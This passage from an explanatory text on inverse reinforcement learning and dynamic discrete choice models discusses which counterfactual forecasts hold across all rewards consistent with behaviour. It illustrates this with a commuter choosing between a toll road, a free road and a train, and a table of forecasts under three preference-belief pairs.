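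The range accounts only for the correlation. It is valid only if everyone has the same $u$, their beliefs are recorded correctly, and the choice formula holds. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) examines the choice formula for sequential choices. In models of these choices, the assumed distribution of unseen influences affects the result twice, first when the analyst estimates the reward and again when the analyst uses that estimate to make a forecast. A careful analyst would therefore vary the assumed distribution too.

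### Predictions that survive without the full reward

Some forecasts are the same for every reward that fits a person's behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that the observer can make such forecasts with the trivial reward, the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities. This reward differs from the true one only by a shaping, which changes the total value of every policy by the same amount. The observer can therefore use it to compare two policies correctly, provided that the person's beliefs and patience stay the same.

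It also predicts what she will do if an option disappears. Suppose a commuter takes the toll road on 50% of mornings, the free road on 30% and the train on 20%, and the toll road closes. In a single choice, the ratio between the remaining options stays the same, so she will take the free road on 60% of mornings and the train on 40%. In a sequential problem, the observer also has to use the commuter's beliefs to work out how losing the option affects the value of future states. Van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for such quantities, including how much value she would lose.

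This forecast needs no assumption about other people, so a correlation between preferences and beliefs can't bias it. It does rely on the choice formula. If the commuter regards the two roads as close substitutes and would rather not take the train, she will probably take the free road for more than 60% of her journeys.

Three pairs of $u$ and $c$ from the range above all fit the commuter whose belief is 0.5 and whose log-odds are 1.4, but they give the same result for only one of the following forecasts.

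| | $u = 6$, $c = 1.6$ | $u = 4$, $c = 0.6$ | $u = 2.8$, $c = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the toll road if she gets a bonus worth 1 for taking the free road | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Use if the toll doubles, and her dislike of it with it | 45% | 69% | 80% |
| Use if she learns that the advantage is 0.3 | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Her real gain from each trip on the toll road if its true advantage is 0.2 | $-0.4$ | 0.2 | 0.56 |

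We can safely predict the effect of the bonus because it adds a known amount to the reward. But the effect of doubling the toll depends on how much she dislikes the toll, which is unknown. Learning that the advantage is 0.3 changes her beliefs, so the forecast depends on $u$.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied which forecasts are safe in a wide range of economic models. They urge caution, according to Rawat and Rust, but find that some important kinds of forecast don't depend on the analyst's identifying assumptions.

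Forecasts are harder to trust when people affect one another. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the same three economists showed in 2017 that a forecast can fail in a game between several firms even when it would be reliable for a single firm. When a policy changes every firm's profits, each firm's rivals behave differently, which affects that firm much like a change in the transition probabilities.

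Commuters affect one another through traffic, so the forecast of 60% is reliable only if the commuter in the table is the only one who gets the bonus for taking the free road. If everyone gets it, the free road will become more crowded, and the toll road's advantage may rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Once she notices, she will take the toll road on 73%, 69% or 66% of mornings, depending on which pair is right.

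The last row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to help her. Her choices show that she expects to gain 1.4 from each trip on the toll road. Whether she actually gains depends on the road's true advantage, which differs from what she believed when she chose. If the true advantage is 0.2, she should avoid the toll road under the first pair and keep using it under the other two. The observer can predict what she will do if she gets a bonus or loses an option, but needs to know $u$ and $c$ to tell whether her mistaken belief makes her worse off.
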